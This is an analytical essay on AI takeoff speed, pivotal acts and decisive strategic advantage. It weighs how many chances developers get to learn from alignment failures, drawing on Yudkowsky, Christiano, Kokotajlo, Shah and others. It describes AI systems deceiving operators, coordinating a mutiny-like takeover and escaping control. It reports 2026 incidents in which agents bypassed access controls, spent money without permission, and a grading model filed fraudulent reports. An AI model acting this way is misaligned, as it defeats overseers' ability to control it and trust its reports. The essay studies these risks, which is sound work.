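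If the cost of building a given AI halves every six months, an actor with 1 percent of the leader's budget can afford it 3.3 years after the leader, and an actor with 0.1 percent can afford it after five years. If the cost halves every two years, the delays are 13 and 20 years. Slower progress gives everyone more time to prepare, but the actor with 0.1 percent can still eventually afford to build the AI.

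More holders mean more chances for one of them to be careless. If each has a 5 percent chance every year of causing a catastrophe, five holders have an 8 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Better alignment and defences might cut each holder's yearly risk to 0.5 percent, which would raise that chance to 78 percent. But if the number of holders also grew to fifty, the chance would fall back to 8 percent. Gradual strengthening has to lower each holder's risk faster than the number of holders grows. A slow takeoff leaves more time for this but doesn't guarantee it.

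The number could rise quickly. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that gap held for the AI that Yudkowsky worries about, anyone with enough chips could run it soon after the shortest period he allowed for. However, developers could withhold the weights of a model they knew to be that dangerous.

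Whether people could stop the spread without AI is mostly a question about politics. Ngo suggested that governments might monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. He also suggested that somebody might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that world leaders would hold AI back. Yudkowsky replied that countries haven't behaved like this in the past, and that any monitoring they would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. He also asked why, if monitoring would work, governments shouldn't start it now. He thought that an AI able to persuade leaders so reliably through demonstrations would have to be a superhuman manipulator, and that this is about the worst kind of AI to try to align.

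In a slow takeoff, governments may refuse monitoring while AI seems harmless and accept it after a serious accident. Christiano is far from sure that they would. He expects no strong consensus about the danger until it is already considerable, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence that people rise to such challenges. He still thinks an agreement to restrict powerful computers is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment is a reason to put more effort into politics. A very fast takeoff would leave little time for a political response, so the claim that humans can't stop the spread unaided is strongest in that case.

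### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak AI would be enough

Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI could not perform a decisive act, and that an AI strong enough to perform one would be dangerous if its goals were wrong. If a weak AI could do it, people could nearly do it themselves. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are, so they need an AI that can think of things they could not. He compares the safe alternatives to a sponge, which is very safe to build but doesn't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't expect a language model that posts scientifically sound arguments on Twitter to stop them either.

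Ngo looked for something in between. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be possible to build a superhuman theorem prover with no wider aims. He said he would immediately switch to working on that if a proof could save the world, but he knew of no such proof. Ngo preferred an AI that makes a breakthrough in alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than an AI that designs molecular machines, because the alignment AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

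Ngo also asked about an AI that only proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how much thinking the plan requires. A program that just prints an instruction to save the world would be safe, he said, but it wouldn't help Ngo save it. A plan that succeeds against determined opponents has to come from something good at getting around opponents, and the AI might come to treat its operators as an obstacle too.

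Training adds another difficulty. Developers normally let an AI fail at a task many times, but they can't do that when the task is burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from safe practice tasks to a dangerous real one. Christiano thinks developers will train AI differently. He expects it to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which would at first involve many humans.

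The dilemma is convincing if one AI has to do one thing in an otherwise unchanged world, which is roughly the situation in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, thousands of organisations would use weak AI for years, and none of them would have to solve the whole problem. Christiano writes that the risk could fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal. Careful and careless people are about equally capable today, but that might change in a slow takeoff, because a careless developer who arrived late would face defenders with better AI.

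So the claim that weak AI can't help does not obviously hold in a slow takeoff, although somebody would still have to keep the defences ahead of the spread for as long as the danger lasted. For this reason Kosoy prefers the term "AI defence system" to "pivotal act". The term covers protection from either one action or permanent effort, while making clear that it needs aligned AI strong enough to provide it.

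### How speed turns a lead into power

The same lead in months gives a developer a larger advantage when AI improves faster. If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the capability of its nearest competitor. For a lead of six months, this ratio is 1.4 if capability doubles once a year, 4 if it doubles every three months and 64 if it doubles every month. To be ten times as capable as its competitor, a developer needs a lead of 40 months at the slowest of these rates and a little over three months at the fastest.

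Doubling times may also shrink during takeoff. Kosoy's model, for example, has hyperbolic growth curves, which become infinite at a definite date. If a competitor follows such a curve six months after the leader, it is behind by a factor of 1 + 6/*m* when the leader is *m* months from that date. The same six-month lead is therefore a factor of 1.5 a year before the date, 7 a month before, and about 27 a week before.

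The formula does not account for theft. A competitor that steals the leader's model closes the gap immediately, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI companies are well short of the security needed to prevent this and could not reach it within a few months. But the thief falls behind again unless it can improve the model as quickly as the leader does. If capability doubles every month, a copy stolen three months ago and not improved since is one-eighth as capable as the leader's current version.

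Selling access to an AI can also shrink the leader's lead, because competitors can train their own models on its answers. Secrecy makes leads hard to measure, since outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use. A company that keeps its best system for its own research may be further ahead than published rankings show, although its competitors may be doing the same.

The largest gap in the formula is between AI capability and military force. A company whose AI is 64 times as good at research does not have 64 times as many weapons. *Against racing to AGI* describes a view on which military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, which take factories and time to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power requires something harder, which is undermining its ability to threaten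 retaliation.

Some people think a short lead could be enough even for that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself rapidly. He expects the resulting military advantage to defeat nuclear deterrents. A pivotal act might require a smaller advantage, since disabling chips is easier than winning a war, but whoever did it would still have to survive the response.

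### Kokotajlo on slow takeoff and decisive advantage

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even in a slow, or "soft", takeoff. He put the chance of a single project or AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, assuming, as in Christiano's slogan, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

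His evidence was military history. He rated countries in Elo points, where a lead of 400 means winning about 90 percent of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He concluded that a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered them. If everything happens 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it happens 100 times faster, four months should be.

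No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its machines secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought a company could do better, because it has far fewer secrets to guard than an economy and only has to guard them for a few years. He expected leaks and spying to continue at human speed while research accelerated. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company can cover its losses for years, as DeepMind's parent was doing at the time.

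Kokotajlo feared that an unaligned AI in the leading project would take over the world. He didn't want anyone else to do so either, and hoped that a project with an aligned AI might use its strength to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reported a serious mistake in his argument that he thought none of his critics had noticed. He had mixed up leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. A company with 90 more secret ideas than its competitor is three years ahead if each of them finds 30 ideas a year. If each finds 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need a lead of 900 ideas to remain three years ahead.

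He compares the two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each developer makes all its own progress, the distance between the cars grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. Discoveries available to everyone are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

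Kokotajlo's correction also limits what we can conclude from the lead formula. Faster progress shortens *D*, but if it shortens *L* by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change. A six-month lead with a doubling time of twelve months gives 1.4, and so does a half-month lead with a doubling time of one month. Faster progress adds to the leader's power only if much of that progress is the leader's own.

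After finding the mistake, Kokotajlo thought that a more widely distributed takeoff made a decisive advantage less likely, but not impossible. He guessed that having 30 percent of the strategically relevant research inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for such an advantage. He had also been surprised to learn that Christiano agreed with him about major nations. Christiano thought one of them could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Christiano doubted only that smaller entities such as companies could do the same.

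Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism with the help of AI, rather than by fighting the US Army. Usually, the company's own AI would have taken over the company first.

The share of progress that a company makes by itself is hard to measure, but AI will probably increase it. Human researchers publish papers and take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. If a company's unreleased AI does the research, fewer people know the results, and competitors lack the tool that produced them. This makes the original argument from 2019 somewhat stronger than it looked in 2021.

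### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also outgrow everyone else without attacking anybody. Tom Davidson considers this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI. Most economies today grow roughly exponentially, so countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to make more of them, which produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating.

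Davidson models this with *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The larger economy grows faster, so its share of output rises. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. In the model, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite after a finite time. Its share reaches 86 percent when nine-tenths of that time has passed, and 98 percent when 99 hundredths has passed.

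The leader must start with more than half of world output, or the other countries can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson estimates that a shift like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise its share to about 70 percent. No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive, but he argues that a leader might accept a short period of slower growth in return for permanent dominance.

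Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leading country's technology. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, a published graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. American AI companies would also earn more by selling to factories abroad, so many of the new robots would be made in places like Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on chips.

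Kokotajlo disagreed, using part of his 2019 argument. He said people copy foreign products at human speed, so if the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is like a 50-year one. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, but Kokotajlo thought their AI would be much worse if only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and he accepted that copying could be too slow in that case. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how quickly factories could multiply and whether the leader could do without other companies that hold essential technology, such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines that print advanced chips.

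Davidson thinks a single company could outgrow the rest of the world but probably wouldn't. He imagines a company that has acquired $1 trillion of robots, factories and other physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion. He would bet against such rapid growth soon after AGI, when he estimates each doubling would take about a year. He has since added that the company would have considerably better AI than early AGI by the time it tried to outgrow the world, which makes success more plausible.

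At one doubling a year, though, the company would need nine years. Yudkowsky thinks the leader has at most two years before others can destroy the world, and nine doublings in two years means one every eleven weeks. Peaceful growth could therefore replace a pivotal act only if takeoff were extremely fast and the leader kept its monopoly throughout.

### How large the leads are now

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. American companies are closer to one another, and the leading company has changed over time. By one conversion of Epoch's index into months, OpenAI has ranged from slightly ahead of the frontier's trend to almost six months behind it, and Google DeepMind from slightly ahead to about seven months behind.

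Caixin Global (2026), however, reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. Both figures could be right, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

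The next table applies the lead formula to the shortest, average and longest gaps that Epoch has found between the two countries.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |
| 14 months | 2.2 times | 25 times | 16,384 times |

If capability doubled once a year, even the longest of these leads would hardly allow one country to overrule the other, but if it doubled every month, the average lead might. Nobody can say with confidence which column fits the present, because index points don't measure power. Steady growth of 14 points a year gives no sign that a month's lead is becoming more valuable. But in 2026 open-weight models lagged by four months, or eight points, and at 14 points a year a four-month lag would be fewer than five points. The larger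 gap may be noise from a few releases, or the frontier may have started to move faster.

A pivotal act would also have to stop the leader's competitors at home, some of which are only weeks or months behind. The leader's advantage over its closest rivals is therefore smaller than the seven-month gap with China.

### What else the same power could do

Christiano also objects to the power a company would have if it did get far enough ahead. Yudkowsky's examples use overwhelming force for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same force would let the company dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".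 A promise to use such power only once, and only against chips, would be difficult to verify or enforce.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how effectively governments would respond if they saw it coming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so a project that builds one to gain a decisive advantage may end up giving that advantage to the AI.

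Yudkowsky could accept much of this, since he doesn't expect any pivotal act to be politically acceptable. He also sets a very low standard for success, writing in *AGI Ruin* that he would settle for a powerful AI that performs its task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Alarming existing governments seems justified to someone who thinks the alternative is almost certain death for everyone, but it is much harder to justify if ordinary politics and gradual strengthening have a fair chance of working. Much of the disagreement between these views is about how much time there will be.

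Kosoy considers some of the criticism justified but finds the comparison unfair. She says the critics tend to assume a slow takeoff with many powerful actors, and then prefer a plan that suits one. She thinks they should also say what they would do in a fast takeoff, where one project gets far ahead of the rest. Her first choice is a trustworthy and competent multinational project. If nobody can set one up, but one group can build an aligned AI by itself, she would have that group bind itself in advance.

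The most important of her commitments is that nobody should predictably regret having supported or failed to oppose the project. The group would obey the law unless breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory about to build an AI that would kill millions, but only if neither persuasion nor the authorities could stop the laboratory in time. The group would compensate economies it disrupted, and its AI would use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions. Kosoy acknowledges that this requires better alignment than Yudkowsky's plan, because the AI has to find plans that respect all these commitments instead of doing one narrow job.

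One commenter asked Kosoy what evidence could show, before anyone acted, that a single project really could take control. She answered that the group wouldn't need to know this, only that its AI was aligned. That isn't entirely reassuring, because her exception lets the group break the law if it judges that a catastrophe is near, and a group that has misjudged takeoff speed may misjudge this too.

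Scott Alexander's partial answer is that a developer that finds it can destroy every competing project should take this as strong evidence that takeoff is fast and that existing regulation was too weak to prevent it. Few developers would have this ability in a slow takeoff, though one might wrongly believe it did.

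## How many chances to learn from failure each speed allows

A fast takeoff gives the leader more power and also leaves less time to make mistakes and correct them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that developers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two.

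### What developers can learn beforehand

Christiano points out that people can already build toy models of alignment failures and work towards understanding the inside of a neural network well enough to meet standards that nobody can meet yet. He worries that nothing will force them to. An aircraft manufacturer has to build planes that stay in the air before it has anything to sell, but an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

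His optimism still depends on speed. He thinks no existing plan for alignment is very likely to work without a lot of iteration. If the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he would much rather have a clearer plan well in advance.

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah put the same distinction to Yudkowsky in November 2021, in the chat log *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah thought people would clearly die if they built a superintelligence they couldn't control and its alignment had failed. He mostly doubted that people would learn "approximately nothing" about that situation from work on controllable AI. He could think of three reasons they might learn so little. Weaker systems might lack the general reasoning that makes stronger ones dangerous, or they might behave well only to survive until they can act. Or takeoff might be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe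 systems.

Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something. In the 1950s the organisers of the Dartmouth project hoped to make great progress towards AI in a single summer. They learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI in 1957. The example fairly illustrates how little one failure teaches. But it is also a reason to want many iterations, because AI researchers went on failing for decades after Dartmouth without killing anybody, and the field eventually produced today's systems.

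Yudkowsky has another argument that more iterations on weak systems won't help enough. He calls an AI corrigible if it lets its developers correct it or switch it off, even when they have built it slightly wrong. When a corrigible AI moves from safe practice tasks to dangerous ones, he expects its competence to carry over but its corrigibility to fail. Shah saw no particular reason to expect corrigibility to carry over, but also no strong reason to expect it to fail.

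Christiano doubts that developers would ever need to make such a large leap, since they can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable. His argument is strongest in a slow takeoff. If capability grows tenfold between rounds of training, the last safe system may be a poor guide to how the first dangerous one will behave.

Carlsmith makes the same point with the Moon landing, which worked on the first attempt because engineers had practised in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough. He thinks the fear about critical tries is largely a fear that no such practice will be possible with AI.

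### Whether there has to be a critical try

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid the critical try. Developers may not know when an AI has become able to take over the world. Getting through that moment safely doesn't end the danger either, because somebody may then build a stronger AI.

He recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. This would be difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead of all others. A fast takeoff therefore makes a critical try more likely and leaves less time to prepare for it.

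A critical try is harder to avoid when the defence consists of other AIs. A company may need a superintelligent AI to protect its network from a superintelligent hacker, and the two together might overpower everyone else. They would have to coordinate first, so Carlsmith suggests denying them private ways to communicate. He also suggests relying where possible on people, on software whose behaviour people can verify, and on AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own. Even so, he expects that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by working together.

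AIs might also disempower people without coordinating, if enough of them seize power independently. If one AI escapes its developer's control in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they probably won't have if the escapes are three days apart. Carlsmith thinks simultaneous escapes are unlikely to happen by chance, but a war could tempt many AIs to act at once, and one visible rebellion could encourage others.

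Faster progress would also shorten the time between unrelated escapes, but governments and companies would still need about as long to respond to each. A series of escapes that would serve as warning shots in a slow takeoff could then amount to a single critical try.

### A model of repeated attempts

A simple model shows how much the number of iterations can matter. Suppose an AI design has one serious flaw. In each iteration, developers fix it with probability *p*, or it causes an irreversible failure with probability *c*. Otherwise nothing is settled and they try again. To succeed on iteration *k*, they first have to get through *k* − 1 unsettled ones, so the chance of this is (1 − *p* − *c*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*. Adding up these chances for the first *N* iterations gives

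*P* = *p*/(*p* + *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *c*)^*N*)

The values in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *c* for AI.

| Chance of a fix (*p*) | Chance of irreversible failure (*c*) | Success within 2 iterations | Within 10 | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 36% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 36% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% | 9% | 33% |

If developers have a fair chance of fixing the flaw in each iteration, they are more than twice as likely to succeed with ten iterations as with two. A two-year takeoff allows eight three-month iterations, which give them a 78 percent chance of success. A two-month takeoff is too short for even one such iteration, so success depends on whether the original design was sound.

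The second row describes AI that is too weak to do lasting harm, so developers lose only time when an attempt fails. Christiano expects them to learn a lot about alignment from such trial and error. The last row describes developers who rarely find the cause of a failure. For them, an irreversible failure is twice as likely as a fix, however long takeoff lasts. A better way of finding flaws would help them much more than extra time.

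The model assumes that developers can tell whether they have fixed the flaw, that the flaw stays the same from one iteration to the next, and that most failures are survivable. People disagree about all three. The model also takes *N* as given, although an accelerating takeoff would allow fewer iterations in its last part than in its first.

### Fixes that only hide the problem

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from the idea that people will probably survive if they can see the problems with AI and iterate on them. He therefore wants researchers to focus on cases where people can't do this. A fast takeoff and a deceptive AI are two such cases, but he thinks some simpler causes prevent iteration more reliably.

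Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, but it keeps failing silently. He thinks AI companies do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. This removes the flaws that raters notice but favours the ones they miss. It can happen even with a weak AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

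In the model, hiding a flaw without fixing it lowers the chance of success most in a slow takeoff. Suppose that in each iteration developers also have a 0.2 probability of hiding the flaw, believing they have fixed it, and no longer looking for it. With *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.02, the chance of success within two iterations falls only from 36 to 32 percent. Within ten it falls from 83 to 47 percent, so developers lose most of the benefit of having more time. Even unlimited time can't raise the chance above 48 percent.

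Ngo objected that Wentworth treats iteration as something that either works or fails. In his view, training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and more research on it might be enough to avoid a catastrophe. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the problems their customers can see even without that research, and that cases in which the extra research would prevent a catastrophe are too rare to matter.

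The model partly supports Ngo. Halving the chance of hiding the flaw, from 0.2 to 0.1, raises the chance of success within ten iterations from 47 to 61 percent. The gain would be much smaller if developers almost never found the real cause, which is closer to what Wentworth believes.

Some of Wentworth's other examples involve no hiding. Somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans, but never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Laboratory tests of leaded petrol showed that it made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use. A slow takeoff helps with such problems only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. If that takes twenty years, a two-year takeoff is hardly better than a two-month one.

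Wentworth also borrows an example from Christiano. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because nobody can score those attempts. Christiano expects people to manage such problems for a while by noticing when their measures of success go wrong and improving them. He fears that this work will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning.

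Yudkowsky's main concern is that everyone will see a warning but be unable to act on it. In a scenario he described to Shah, an AI at DeepMind visibly starts manipulating people. This causes an enormous fuss, and the company's leaders understand what is happening. But every easy fix removes only the visible sign of the problem, while AGI keeps getting easier for others to build.

He expected better tools for inspecting neural networks to have much the same result, giving developers stronger evidence that an AI was dangerous but no way to make it safe. He guessed that about 5 percent of ideas for such tools work, so testing 60 of his own might produce three that do. In terms of the model, he thinks *p* is very small and competitors limit *N*.

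### A problem that changes between iterations

One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that the problem developers are iterating on changes during a slow takeoff, as AI becomes more capable. A fix for one generation of AI may not work for the next.

Suppose that in each generation, developers have a 20 percent chance of fixing a flawed design, and a sound design has a 30 percent chance of acquiring a serious new flaw. In the long run, the chance that the newest AI is sound settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40 percent. If each generation differs less from the last, so that a new flaw appears only 5 percent of the time, the chance settles at 80 percent. If developers keep the larger steps but make four attempts at fixing each generation before moving on, it settles at about 66 percent. So a slow takeoff helps if developers use the time to take smaller steps or do more work between steps, but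 not if they only release more generations.

Yudkowsky argues that some problems will stay hidden until an AI is capable enough to deceive its operators, so developers can't study them in advance. Christiano replies that developers can study deception itself in advance. He says they will die if they fail to solve it, but that solving it would let them study everything it was hiding. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the remaining problems would become visible only when AI is already powerful, and developers would still need time to work on them.

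### Whether early failures will be survivable

Rohin Shah has argued for years that researchers will mostly correct the causes of early AI failures. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, he very roughly estimated a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the far future did nothing more. His most important reason was that AI would develop gradually, so it would first fail in ways short of extinction, and researchers would correct the causes instead of patching over them.

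Shah expected people to disagree with the last step, and supported it with the example of fairness. When researchers found that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, they started a lot of work on the problem. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to visible failures, but also that companies don't necessarily wait for a solution.

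Shah's optimism depends heavily on takeoff speed. He has said he struggles to imagine what people mean by a fast takeoff, but that when he tried to predict the outcome of one anyway, he put the chance of catastrophe at something like 80 percent.

Shah described to Kokotajlo a hypothetical example of a useful early failure. A company's AI takes orders at restaurants, and customers discover that it will give them a free meal if they tell it about a painful break-up. The company loses millions of dollars before it replaces the AI with human cashiers. Engineers take several months to work out that the AI had learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other income, and that it gave away meals because guilty customers leave large tips. Safety researchers then use the case to show how an AI can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. Kokotajlo worried that several months was too long.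 Shah thought it was acceptable for such a weak AI, because the economy would not yet have sped up much.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, doubts there will be a useful warning of deception. He expects the most advanced AIs to be very similar, because developers will copy or slightly modify the same few systems. If the first is deceptive and its developers don't notice during training, most of the others will be deceptive too. They could then cooperate, wait for the best moment and turn against people at once. The defence Carlsmith describes, in which some AIs hold others in check, would fail at the same time.

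Shah replied that AIs that share algorithms may still differ in alignment, because developers give each one further training for its own task. Hubinger thought this extra training would only point a general system at a task, without changing what it was ultimately trying to do. Shah also argued that if individual AIs' abilities grow gradually, so do those of the whole group, and a group that could barely deceive anybody wouldn't suddenly carry out a perfect conspiracy.

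Kokotajlo thought Hubinger's argument held even without a sudden jump. He compared AIs to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors may grow more resentful and better organised every week, but they keep quiet until they expect to win, so the captain sees no failed attempts. Similarly, if AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances of success before they can take over, their first attempt may succeed.

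Shah agreed that this could happen with an attempt to take over the world. He didn't see why it would apply to smaller deceptions, since people constantly deceive one another without being able to take over the world. He gave rough probabilities for four kinds of warning shot, assuming that progress was continuous and that nobody had solved the problem by the time capable enough AIs were doing a significant amount of work.

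| Kind of warning shot | Example | Shah's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under a rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage, reported everywhere | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to release an engineered pandemic and fails | 20% |

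Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. Shah included anything that could bring experts to agree, even a laboratory discovery. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm from an AI already in use. Kokotajlo expected smaller warning shots to make companies and governments only moderately more careful.

### What developers learned from failures in 2026

Shah was right that AI would misbehave in survivable ways first. In July 2026 OpenAI described problems with an internal model that had led it to take the model offline and build new safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the company for its candour and for withdrawing the model, though the behaviour did not surprise him.

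OpenAI was less open about another episode. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a disused German website for programmers, and reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Later that month, Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems.

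OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In some, agents got around restrictions on data or spent money without permission. These resemble the crimes in Shah's second category, but the cases Forlini describes came from testing and internal research, so they would probably not meet Hubinger's stricter definition. An AI that OpenAI used to grade other models also tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Shah expected to see this sort of small deception early, though a more capable AI might still wait before trying to deceive anyone.

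Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It learned of three June incidents only in August or September. In a two-month takeoff, those discoveries would have come too late to be useful. The delay seems to have shortened since then, because OpenAI disclosed a 6 October incident within ten days.

Finding these failures did not require outwitting a skilled deceiver. In two of the cases Forlini describes, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical before it went ahead. Better monitoring could have caught the failures sooner. The automated grading was a more serious problem, since a grader marked some of an agent's answers correct even though the agent had bypassed access controls to get them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful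 cheating in this way, making it more common, much as Wentworth's executive rewarded silent errors.

OpenAI says it has since tightened security, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved how it grades alignment and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning. Only the change in grading addresses a likely cause of the misbehaviour. The others are still valuable because they contain the damage or help people notice it, which lowers *c* and makes the next failure easier to study.

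Some failures appear only when the public uses a model. OpenAI has described a method in which an AI reads conversations for subtle signs that a user was badly served, including ones the user isn't aware of giving. This could uncover problems nobody thought to test for. But it relies on people reacting in some way when a model fails them, so it could miss harms like that of leaded petrol, which drivers didn't react to.

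OpenAI's decision to take its internal model offline supports Shah's view that companies will respond to failures before a catastrophe. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has removed the cause of a failure or just trained a model that does better on the same tests.

If developers respond to a failed test by training the model on similar cases, its score may improve even if it behaves no better elsewhere. A developer who sees only the score would count this as a fix. Developers could catch at least some of these false fixes by keeping part of their testing separate from training.

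If a correction works only in situations like the ones used to teach it, developers have to repeat it for each new generation of AI and each new use. A takeoff of a year or two leaves time for only a few rounds of correction.

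## What weaker AI systems can do before dangerous ones arrive

Developers may not have to make all those corrections themselves. Well before AI could take over the world, it may be able to suggest research ideas, run experiments or find flaws in software. How much this helps depends on how useful AI becomes before it is dangerous, and on how long developers have to use it before then.

Christiano bases much of his case against pivotal acts on this period. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says aligned AI can lower the risk from unaligned AI by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up "free energy", his term for unused opportunities that an uncontrolled AI could exploit to gain power quickly. He therefore thinks no particular act has to be pivotal. He adds that searching for one gives people unrealistic ideas about what AI companies should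 do.

Weaker AI systems can contribute to safety research, demonstrate the dangers of AI, and use up "free energy", meaning the opportunities an unaligned AI could exploit, but all three take time. Research results only help if developers can build them into the next system before it becomes dangerous. A demonstration needs an AI that is capable enough to misbehave alarmingly but too weak to do lasting harm, and people then need time to react. To use up free energy, aligned AI has to be at work in companies, computer networks and armies before an unaligned one can exploit them.

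The gains might also compound. One commenter on the 2021 debate imagined partly aligned AIs making an unaligned successor slightly less likely, so that each generation is more aligned on average than the last. If each generation cut the chance of an unaligned successor by a fifth, 64 percent of the original risk would remain after two generations and 33 percent after five. But each generation has to be in use long enough to have this effect.

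Christiano thinks AI will probably take years, and possibly only months, to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable.

### Alignment research as a pivotal act

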